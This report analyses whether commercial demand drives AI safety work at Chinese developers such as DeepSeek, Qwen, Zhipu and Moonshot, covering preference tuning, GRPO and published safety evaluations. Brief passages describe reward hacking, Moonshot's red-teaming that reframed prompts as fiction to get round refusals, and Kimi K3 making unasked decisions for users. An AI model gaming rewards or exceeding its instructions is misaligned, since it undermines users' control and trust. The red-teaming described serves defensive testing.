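# Chinese frontier AI developers as a test of what commercial demand does for AI safety

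## The companies, the pattern and the question

DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu and Moonshot are four of China's leading developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. During 2025 their models came close to the best American ones, and people worldwide now download and build on them. The four have worked hard to make their models useful to customers and acceptable to Chinese regulators. Until 2026 they published much less on whether those models could help someone cause mass harm or could escape human control.

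Because of that imbalance, people now cite them as evidence in an argument about AI developers everywhere. One side holds that a company selling AI has a commercial reason to make it safe, because nobody pays for a product that misbehaves. The other side replies that customers pay only for the kinds of safety they notice. The Chinese companies seem like a good test, but how good depends on what sort of companies they are and what one means by safety.

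### The four companies

All four companies release open-weight models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine its output, and publishing them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Most of the companies also offer a hosted service, which users reach through the developer's website, app or programming interface (API). On a hosted service, the developer can place filters between the user and the model. The downloaded weights do not include these filters, so a model can behave quite differently in the two settings.

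Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model of January 2025, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, made it famous. Nvidia, the chip maker, then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford survey of Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The company sells API access and has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, but it has no conventional business model, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of dispatches from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. It nonetheless raised outside money for the first time in June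 2026, in a round that kept Liang in control, and he repeatedly told investors that the aim was still artificial general intelligence, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. By the end of October a second round had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. State investors supplied 27% of it, compared with 2% of the June round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information.

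Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the publicly traded Alibaba Group. The first version appeared in April 2023. Qwen3, released two years later under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, covers 119 languages and ranges from models small enough to run on a phone to one with 235 billion parameters. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba earns money from this indirectly, because a firm that adopts a free Qwen model is likely to buy Alibaba's server capacity to run it and the business software Alibaba builds around it. Alibaba has kept some models closed, which lab leaders in Shanghai described to Graylin and colleagues as a business decision rather than a political one.

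Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Alibaba, Tencent and several state bodies invested in it, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). Its GLM models are general-purpose but also do well at coding. It released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July 2025, and the GLM-5 series followed in 2026. Zhipu used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on its customers' own machines. But 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that 86.5% of its revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 came from its open platform and API. It lost 2.07 billion yuan in the same period.

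Yang Zhilin started Moonshot in Beijing in 2023, and its later backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Its chatbot and models are both called Kimi. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and specialises in coding and in operating software tools. Kimi K3 came out a year later, just before the Shanghai conference. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, and it publishes weights under an MIT licence with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, credit the model.

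Besides these four, the field includes ByteDance, which trains the models behind the Doubao chatbot; MiniMax, another start-up; Tencent, which builds models and also invests in its rivals; and Baidu. Baidu's chief executive had been among the most vocal defenders of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

### Three things that people call safety

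The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Graylin and colleagues point out that in Chinese debates about AI it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to the danger of losing control of a machine. The English word "safety" is also used loosely. ByteDance formed a department for "AI data and safety" in August 2026, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) listed its work as sourcing, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality. It is therefore clearer to use three separate terms.

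*Product alignment* is training that makes a model do what its users and customers want, such as follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse embarrassing requests. *Content compliance* is training and filtering that keep a model's output, including on politics, within Chinese law. *Catastrophic-risk work* is research, testing and rules meant to prevent mass harm from AI-aided cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control over an AI system.

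A programmer might give a model a function and ask why it crashes when the input list is empty. Training the model to find the bug and explain it without a lecture is product alignment. The programmer can check the answer within a minute, and will move to a rival's model if the answers are often wrong.

Chinese rules bar public chatbots from answering frankly when a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, the day the Chinese army crushed the protests in Beijing. After content compliance, a model declines, changes the subject or gives the official account. Few people who ask that question want a refusal. The pressure for content compliance comes instead from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* reports that agreement with the Communist Party's definitions of safety makes up a substantial part of the tests the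 regulator lays out for models.

A request for help in making a flu virus spread more easily between people is harder to classify. The model should refuse, but a refusal does not show that anyone has done catastrophic-risk work, because product alignment also trains models to turn down requests that would bring bad publicity. Nor does it show whether the model could give a trained biologist real help, or whether it would still refuse if the user split the task into innocent-looking pieces. If the model is open-weight, someone can also download it and train the refusals away. To assess these risks, a developer needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause mass harm. The developer may also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A chatbot user would see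 none of this work, and two models that give the same refusal may have had very different amounts of it.

### The pattern and the claim

Sorted this way, the Chinese record up to mid-2026 is lopsided. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety-test results of any kind for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), although the companies may have run tests in private. Graylin and colleagues came away from conversations in Shanghai with a similar impression, that labs there generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, that regulators concentrated on content, and that the labs worried little about loss of control. But Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek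 added twelve pages on safety when its R1 paper went through peer review.

Some people conclude from this that commercial demand alone yields mostly product alignment. The weak form of this claim is that demand leads developers to fund product alignment, and the strong form adds that it leads them to fund almost no other safety work.

The weak form is easy to believe, and one can check it fairly directly by looking at what the companies train their models to do and who buys the models. The strong form is much harder to establish because it claims that something is absent. A developer that publishes no dangerous-capability evaluation may have had no customer who asked for one. But it may also have run the evaluation without publishing it, or judged its models too weak to be worth testing, and in either case the lack of a published evaluation is little evidence about demand. Evidence for the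 weak form does not establish the strong form either. Programmers pay for good coding answers, but it does not follow that banks, insurers or foreign governments would, or would not, pay for proof that a model cannot help with a cyberattack.

The word "alone" is also a problem, because none of these companies answers only to customers. They do content compliance because the law requires it, and customers supply only part of their money. Zhipu lost more than two yuan for every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek's valuation rests on its standing as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will support it. Ordinary text assistants earn little inside China, so growth depends increasingly on buyers abroad. For much of the group, commercial demand therefore means partly what foreign developers pay for today and partly what investors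 guess customers will pay for later. This makes the Chinese companies a less pure case of market pressure than they first appear, though it does not refute the claim.

There are four main explanations for the pattern:

1. Customer demand: the companies did the work that buyers noticed and paid for, and buyers did not ask for catastrophic-risk work.

2. Regulation: Chinese rules made control of content a condition of launching a product and for years demanded little on mass harm, so the effort went where the rules pointed.

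3. Ideas and people: the founders and early researchers came from circles in which catastrophe from AI was not a central worry, whereas some American laboratories began with people who thought about little else.

4. Distance from the frontier: the companies trailed the most capable models of the day, and a developer in that position can reasonably expect dangerous capabilities to turn up in somebody else's model first.

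More than one of these may be true. The strong form of the claim needs the first to do most of the work.

### How a comparison could settle it

Nobody can rerun DeepSeek's history with different customers, but one can compare companies using what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, which means finding cases that are alike in all conditions but one and seeing whether the outcome differs. For example, two developers might sell similar models to similar customers under the same law, at the same distance from the frontier, while only one has founders who worry about catastrophe. If that one publishes far more work on catastrophic risk, the founders' ideas are the likely reason. If both publish the same amount, ideas probably matter less than people think. Real companies never match this closely, so the practical substitute is to collect several imperfect pairs and hope that they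 are imperfect in different ways.

China and the United States are the most obvious pair to compare but a poor one, because they differ in several conditions at once. Developers in China must register a public generative AI service with regulators before launch, a step called filing, while American developers have faced no equivalent requirement on content. Chinese companies have also mostly worked behind the frontier, their home customers pay less, and their founders had different intellectual surroundings. Each of the four explanations therefore predicts that Chinese developers would publish less catastrophic-risk work than the leading American ones, so finding that they do cannot show which explanation is right. US export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, are a possible fifth explanation. Several people at the Shanghai conference argued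 that laboratories short of computing power will cut corners on testing. They had an interest in saying so, as they would like the controls lifted, but the argument has some merit.

Comparisons between companies that differ in fewer ways are more informative. Chinese companies share a legal system but have different owners, customers and founders, so national law alone cannot explain the differences among them. A European or American developer that also trails the frontier is like the Chinese companies in that respect but has a different regulator.

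One can also compare a company with its own past, because the pattern held until about mid-2026 and has since begun to change. In the dispatches by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo saw signs of a shift in Shanghai in July, and several developers have introduced new measures since then. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the most recent, a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December that covers cyber, chemical, biological, manipulation and loss-of-control risks.

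Unfortunately, several other conditions also changed in 2026. The models grew more capable, state investors took a larger share of DeepSeek's funding, and in September China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The order of events helps somewhat to separate their effects. A rule that came after a company's new policy did not require that policy, although the company may have acted early because it expected the rule.

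## How Chinese developers tune models to users' preferences

A developer builds a language model in two broad phases, pre-training and post-training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. *Preference tuning* then adjusts the model toward answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate higher.

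People who cite the Chinese companies as evidence about commercial demand often assume that the companies invested heavily in preference tuning. The companies have published technical reports describing what they rewarded, so readers can partly check this assumption.

### Learning from comparisons

Suppose a user wants a letter of complaint to a landlord. The developer has the model write two versions, and a person marks the better one, because people find it easier to choose between two letters than to give each a consistent mark out of ten. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer fits a *reward model* to them, typically a copy of the language model altered to output a single number instead of text.

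The usual way to connect those numbers to people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the probabilities. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

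The developer then trains the language model against the reward model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training raises the probability of answers that scored well. The reward model is only an imitation of human judgment, however, and with enough training the language model will find answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. A common precaution is to charge the model for drifting away from its starting point. The training then maximises

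average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probabilities over possible answers, and β sets the price of drifting.

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the ideal solution to the problem above has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this means that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned model makes it, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences. The developer can therefore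 train directly on the recorded choices by minimising

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the tuned and starting models, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A while halving that of B, σ rises to about 0.53, and reducing the loss further would raise it more. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. In its basic form, though, it learns from a fixed set of pairs, so training provides no feedback on the new kinds of answer the model starts to write as it improves.

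### Group relative policy optimization

The reinforcement learning route has a cost of its own. To know whether a reward of 0.6 is good news, the training needs some idea of what to expect on that prompt. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets this from a second network that estimates the expected reward and is often as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's researchers removed that network in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper of 2024. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the average of the group as the expectation. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

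advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four emails declining an invitation, and they receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. The first email is 0.3 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.3/0.224, or about −1.34. The others get about −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the tokens of the last two emails more likely and those of the first two less likely, with three times as much weight on the best and worst emails as on the middle two.

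Zhipu's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes training the model of that name with the same advantage formula and 32 answers per prompt. To limit each update, the training stops raising a token's probability in a good answer once it is 28% higher than when the model wrote the answer, and stops lowering it in a bad answer once it is 20% lower. Zhipu dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model because this sped up improvement.

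Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same four advantages as the much more spread-out rewards in the example. If the scores come from a reward model that isn't accurate to two decimal places, GRPO will amplify noise. Moonshot's formula in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the rewards in the example would give advantages of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the nearly equal ones would give advantages close to zero. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Alibaba's updated Qwen3 models used another variant, group sequence policy optimization, which applies the limit on each update to whole answers rather than single tokens.

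None of these formulas needs a reward model. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution or run code against its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as keeping the training objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback but replacing the reward model. If 8 of 32 attempts at a problem are right, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 32 are right or all 32 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Zhipu chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

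### What people and reward models judged

Zhipu's early work closely followed the usual method of training on human comparisons. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), Zhenyu Hou and colleagues at Zhipu and Tsinghua described collecting human preferences for the publicly used ChatGLM chatbot, fitting a reward model to them, and using it to train the chatbot with both PPO and DPO. Because people tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality, so the team balanced its data to weaken that link. On Chinese tasks, the tuned model won on average 15% more often than the version trained only to imitate examples.

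DeepSeek's R1 relied much less on human preferences. Most of its reinforcement learning used rules that checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last stage. The helpfulness model judged just the final answer, since that is the part users rely on, while the harmlessness model also judged the written reasoning. According to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, that stage ran for 1,700 steps, with preference rewards used only in the final 400 because longer exposure encouraged reward hacking. DeepSeek used its own V3 model, rather than human judges, to compare the 66,000 pairs of answers behind the helpfulness model. For the harmlessness model, it used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines.

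Alibaba post-trained Qwen3 in four stages. The model first learned to imitate long worked solutions. It was then trained on 3,995 checkable problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Over 170 steps of this training, the largest version's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The third stage taught the model to answer either with or without written reasoning. The fourth was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and formats, using tools, and giving open-ended answers that people would like. Only this stage used human preferences as a source of reward. Its rewards came from fixed rules, from a model that compared the answer with a reference answer, and, where no reference existed, from a reward model trained on human preferences. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models mostly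 by having them imitate the larger ones.

### Models that grade themselves

For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot relied even less on human judges. When a task has no checkable answer, K2 writes several responses and compares them in pairs against written criteria, or rubrics. Some rubrics set general aims, such as clarity, relevance and fluent conversation. Others forbid known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the model's own answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

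A model that grades its own outputs may learn to reward its own faults. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the report by Nain (2025), explains that Moonshot counters this by continually refining the critic with signals from tasks that have checkable answers. This makes the critic better at assessing reasoning, but it is less clear that it helps the critic assess tact. Moonshot also acknowledged that the rubrics may favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous.

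DeepSeek did something similar with V4, its 2026 flagship. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using conventional reward models on tasks that are hard to check. Instead, V4 itself reasons about each answer using a rubric and then judges it. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train V4 to judge and to answer together, and writes that this needs only minimal human annotation.

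Zhipu used a wider mix of methods for GLM-5. The model's general training aims for basic correctness, which includes following instructions and not inventing facts; "emotional intelligence", which covers empathy, insight and a natural style; and quality in particular tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. Zhipu combines three sources of reward because each fails in a different way. Fixed rules are precise but narrow, conventional reward models are steady but easier to exploit, and models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but less consistent. Zhipu also used answers by skilled human writers as examples of style, because models trained only on model-written text drift towards verbose and formulaic prose.

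With K2.5, Moonshot extended its use of model judges from conversation to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents, where they supplement automated checks. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* lists the judges' criteria as helpfulness, readiness of the response, relevance, the right amount of detail, attractive output and strict obedience to instructions. The company describes these as values "critical to user experiences". It uses several alternative rubrics so that the model cannot learn to satisfy only one of them. K2.5's training also rewards brevity on problems the model already solves reliably. In tests on an earlier Kimi model, this cut output by 25 to 30% with little loss of quality, which would lower bills for customers who pay by the token.

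### Training on whole jobs

The largest change in the 2026 recipes is the move from single answers to long tasks, which a model works through by running programs, searching the web or editing files. A model that works this way is called an agent. To train one, a developer needs a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where the model can act, and a way to tell whether the model succeeded.

Zhipu built more than 10,000 such environments from real software engineering problems for GLM-5, and added command-line tasks and difficult searches. GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, uses the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes every improvement to post-training, according to SemiAnalysis. In one of the new exercises, the model worked in a machine learning engineer's environment and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output had not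 got worse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Zhipu needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build them, and for some tasks the agents also produced the reward signals.

Moonshot did this on an even larger scale for Kimi K3. It created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then merged their skills into a single model.

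DeepSeek's V4 uses the same device with more than ten teachers, most likely because training one model on everything at once tends to make it better at some things and worse at others. The combined model, or student, writes its own answers, and at each token the training compares the student's probabilities with those of the teachers. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum,

loss = w₁ × D(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × D(student, teacher 2) + …

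where D is the divergence between two models' probabilities and the weights reflect how important each teacher is. A company that cared more about code than conversation could express that directly in the weights. DeepSeek has since released V4.1-Flash, whose technical report has a subtitle about compressing the model's working memory, as cited in *RoboValue* (2026), a robotics paper.

Alibaba has become the least open of the four about its methods. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of that closed model as undisclosed. Alibaba did explain its general approach, which it calls environment scaling. It separates the task, the software through which the model acts, and the program that checks the result, so that engineers can recombine them. The Context's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026) adds that this should stop the model from learning shortcuts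 that work in only one setting. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* reported that Qwen3.7-Max's rank across eight benchmarks rose as Alibaba added environments, though the Qwen team had designed several of those benchmarks. Its successor, Qwen3.8-Max, came out with no technical report or model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The Qwen3 report of 2025 therefore seems to be the fullest account of how Alibaba trains a flagship model, and it may describe methods that the company has since abandoned.

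### A classifier for deployment

Some safety work is done outside the model itself. In October 2025 the Qwen team published the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes classifiers that detect harmful user prompts and model responses. Anyone can download them and run one alongside a chatbot. They come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of the safety of Arabic language models, describes their two designs. The generative version takes a complete prompt or response and outputs a verdict, a category of harm and, for responses, whether the model refused. The streaming version outputs a verdict after every token, so a service can cut off an answer partway through.

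Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. A strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode treats it as safe, so a children's tutoring service and a fiction-writing service can use the same classifier. Qwen3Guard had the best score on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. For its Chinese and multilingual averages, the Qwen team used whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. A service has to choose a mode in advance, so those averages somewhat overstate the performance it would get.

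Qwen3Guard's categories of harm include violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, self-harm, personal data, copyright and politically sensitive topics. It puts instructions for making weapons under violence and has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons. It is thus mainly a tool for keeping a product lawful and respectable. It could stop some dangerous requests on a hosted service, but it does not measure how much the underlying model could help with them.

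The team also tried using the classifier, Qwen3Guard, as a source of reward. A model rewarded only for output that Qwen3Guard classified as safe could easily score well by refusing, so they added rewards for being helpful and for not refusing unnecessarily.

### Sorting the rewards by purpose

The table sorts the rewards that the companies describe by the purpose they mainly serve.

| What earned a higher reward | Models | Main purpose |
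|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in mathematics and science, or working code | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 | Product alignment |
| Finishing a job with software tools | Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5 | Product alignment |
| Helpfulness, style and following instructions | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 | Product alignment |
| Shorter reasoning | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.5 | Product alignment, through lower cost |
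| Avoiding harmful output | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 | Product alignment and content compliance, with some overlap with catastrophic risk |
| Staying within political limits | No separate reward described | Content compliance |
| Refusing help with weapons of mass destruction, or accepting human control | No separate reward described | Catastrophic-risk work |

The fifth row is the hardest to place. For Kimi K2, Moonshot's staff wrote prompts about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model then rewrote the prompts to get round K2's refusals, for instance by presenting a request as fiction or academic discussion. K2 answered, and another model judged whether the attack had worked. The same procedure would also work for questions about pathogens, but the risks Moonshot named are those that embarrass an ordinary chatbot company. In the later recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K2.5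 and DeepSeek-V4, the general rewards do not mention harm.

Developers may well have done such training despite the empty rows. Chinese chatbots do refuse political questions, and Chinese law gives their developers reason to make sure of it, but the recipes hardly mention the subject. The R1 paper includes one piece of evidence, apparently by accident. R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, which was lower than the older V3's score. DeepSeek explained that R1 refused to answer some of the questions after its safety training, and that it would have scored above 70% without this training. The paper does not identify the refused questions, but they seem likely to have been political, because a test of plain facts contains few requests for dangerous help.

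If a company can leave work that the law practically obliges it to do out of its reports, it can leave out other work too. But the missing catastrophic-risk rewards are better evidence of missing work than the missing political ones, because a company that sells to programmers abroad has an obvious reason not to advertise its political training, whereas training a model to refuse help with nerve agents would reflect well on it. The missing catastrophic-risk rewards are still only moderate evidence. Such training could also have taken place in supervised fine-tuning, where Zhipu, for example, describes only broad categories of data.

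### The same update for any purpose

GRPO uses the same calculation whatever the rewards measure. Suppose the four rewards from the earlier example, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, measure how courteously four drafts reply to an angry customer. The advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34, and the model becomes more polite. If the drafts are instead programs that pass one, two, three and four of five tests, the rewards and advantages are the same, and the model becomes a better programmer. If the grader measures how closely four answers about 1989 keep to the official account, the model learns political evasion. A grader that rewarded declining questions about making a virus more transmissible would teach the model to decline them.

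The four companies therefore already have most of the machinery for training refusals on catastrophic risks. They would still need prompts and grading criteria, and for biology, writing these requires specialists who can tell a textbook question from a dangerous one. This would probably cost little compared with 51.2 million sandboxes, so lack of technique is a poor explanation for the gap, at least for refusals. Dangerous-capability evaluations are separate work that developers can't do by changing the training reward.

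Moonshot reports that K2.5 scored 41.3 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in real software from a brief description. Moonshot lists the score among K2.5's coding results, as a sign of skill in security analysis, but a safety team might run the same test to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release.

### How much rests on human preferences

The evidence since 2024 suggests that the companies did not invest heavily in preference tuning in the narrow sense of collecting human judgments and training on them. DeepSeek confined preference rewards to a late part of R1's training and used a model to make the comparisons, and by V4 it needed very few human annotations. Moonshot replaced human judges with rubrics. It also built a pipeline of synthetic tasks to avoid depending on costly human demonstrations of tool use, as jianyuh (2025) notes in *Read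 on Kimi-K2*. Human labour has shifted towards writing rubrics, reference answers and test problems. The clearest exception is Zhipu, which used style examples written by people.

If preference tuning includes the use of models that imitate human judgments, it remains an important part of every training recipe described in detail, and Moonshot extended it to coding and search agents in K2.5. Checkable tasks still seem to make up more of the training. Two of the three domains in which Moonshot trained teachers for K3 were agentic work and coding, and two of GLM-5's three main stages of reinforcement learning dealt with reasoning and agentic tasks. Counting teachers or stages is a crude measure, since one stage may use fifty times as much computing power as another, and the companies have not published a breakdown of spending that would show which gets more.

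Moonshot's own account of K3's weaknesses suggests that the company did not put users' preferences above everything else. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026) lists "excessive proactiveness" as one weakness. Because the training emphasised long and difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and Moonshot advises customers who want firmer boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. Moonshot also concedes that people will find K3 clearly less satisfying to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it comes close to them on many benchmarks.

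Training with checkable rewards is still commercial. A programmer who pays for Kimi wants code that runs, and a test suite measures that better than a panel of annotators could. Moonshot says it built its internal evaluations of office work from problems that recur when real users work with agents. Checkable rewards can therefore be a more direct response to customers than preference tuning. The premise that Chinese developers tune models to users' preferences holds up well if it is restated as a claim that they invest heavily in making models useful.

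The restated premise, however, gives less support to the claim about safety. Some post-training teaches models to solve harder problems, which is ordinary capability research that every developer would pay for whether or not it cared about safety. The relevant spending is on training that governs how a model behaves towards its users, such as following instructions, admitting ignorance and staying within the limits of a task. The part of this spending that can be shown to result from commercial demand is much less than the total spent on post-training.

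## How much work on catastrophic risk they have published

The training recipes barely cover catastrophic risk, but dangerous-capability evaluations happen outside training. A developer may skip these evaluations, run them privately or publish them. Outsiders can count only the published ones, and much of the argument about Chinese companies relies on those counts.

### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis's count, published in October 2026, covers 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and another start-up, StepFun. For each release, the firm looked for a published safety result that it could match to that version of the model. According to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news article about the study, the firm accepted results on harmful answers, privacy, refusals, dangerous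 capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A matching result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matching result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A matching result, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Neither a matching result nor a complete absence of disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

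The third and fourth rows come from subtraction. China Economic Review counts 31 releases with a matching result and 813 with no disclosure, which leaves 13 in neither group. Those 13 probably came with some statement about safety but no result for that model.

When results came late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. The delay matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

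Most of what qualified for the count was not catastrophic-risk work, since a document could qualify with just a score for refusing to write insults. SecurityLab reports that only three documents included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities, and that Zhipu came closest to assessing these properly, for GLM-5.3. The number for catastrophic risk is therefore closer to three than to 31. Yet by June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers had systems that were formidable at coding, reasoning and agentic work, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security.

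The percentages are harder to interpret than the raw numbers. The nine companies made 857 releases, or about 95 each. That is far more than the number of flagship models any of them has built, so the total must include many smaller versions and updates. A company that tests its flagship thoroughly, publishes everything, and then releases 19 small variants without publishing results for them scores 5%. A company that publishes one refusal score for one small chatbot, and nothing for its flagship or its 18 other models, gets the same score. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developers tested language models for catastrophic risks.

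Reasoning models such as R1 give a fairer picture because nearly all of them date from late 2024 or after. SemiAnalysis found published results for only 7% of them, which SecurityLab calls the most noticeable gap. That is somewhat better than the average for all releases, but still low for the models most likely to be dangerous.

SemiAnalysis's sample contains no Western developers, so the 3.6% can't be compared with a Western figure. Google and Meta also release many small variants, so counting every release might make them look worse than their reputations. The study is good evidence that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, but weaker evidence that they publish fewer than other developers do. They very likely do publish fewer than the leading American laboratories, which routinely release long safety documents with their flagship models.

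### Testing that the public does not see

Chinese developers run safety tests that they do not publish, because filing with the regulator requires them. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reported that the regulator's standards require a developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Many of the models without any safety disclosure must have gone through this process, or run inside services that did.

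But this testing is for content compliance, and the companies may not have been as diligent about pathogens or cyberattacks, where no comparable rule required it. There is less evidence of private testing for catastrophic risks, and some of the best evidence concerns a state body rather than the companies: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT has found high safety and security risks in some Chinese models, but it has anonymised most of its results. Customers can't use the anonymous results to choose between models, and researchers can't match them to releases.

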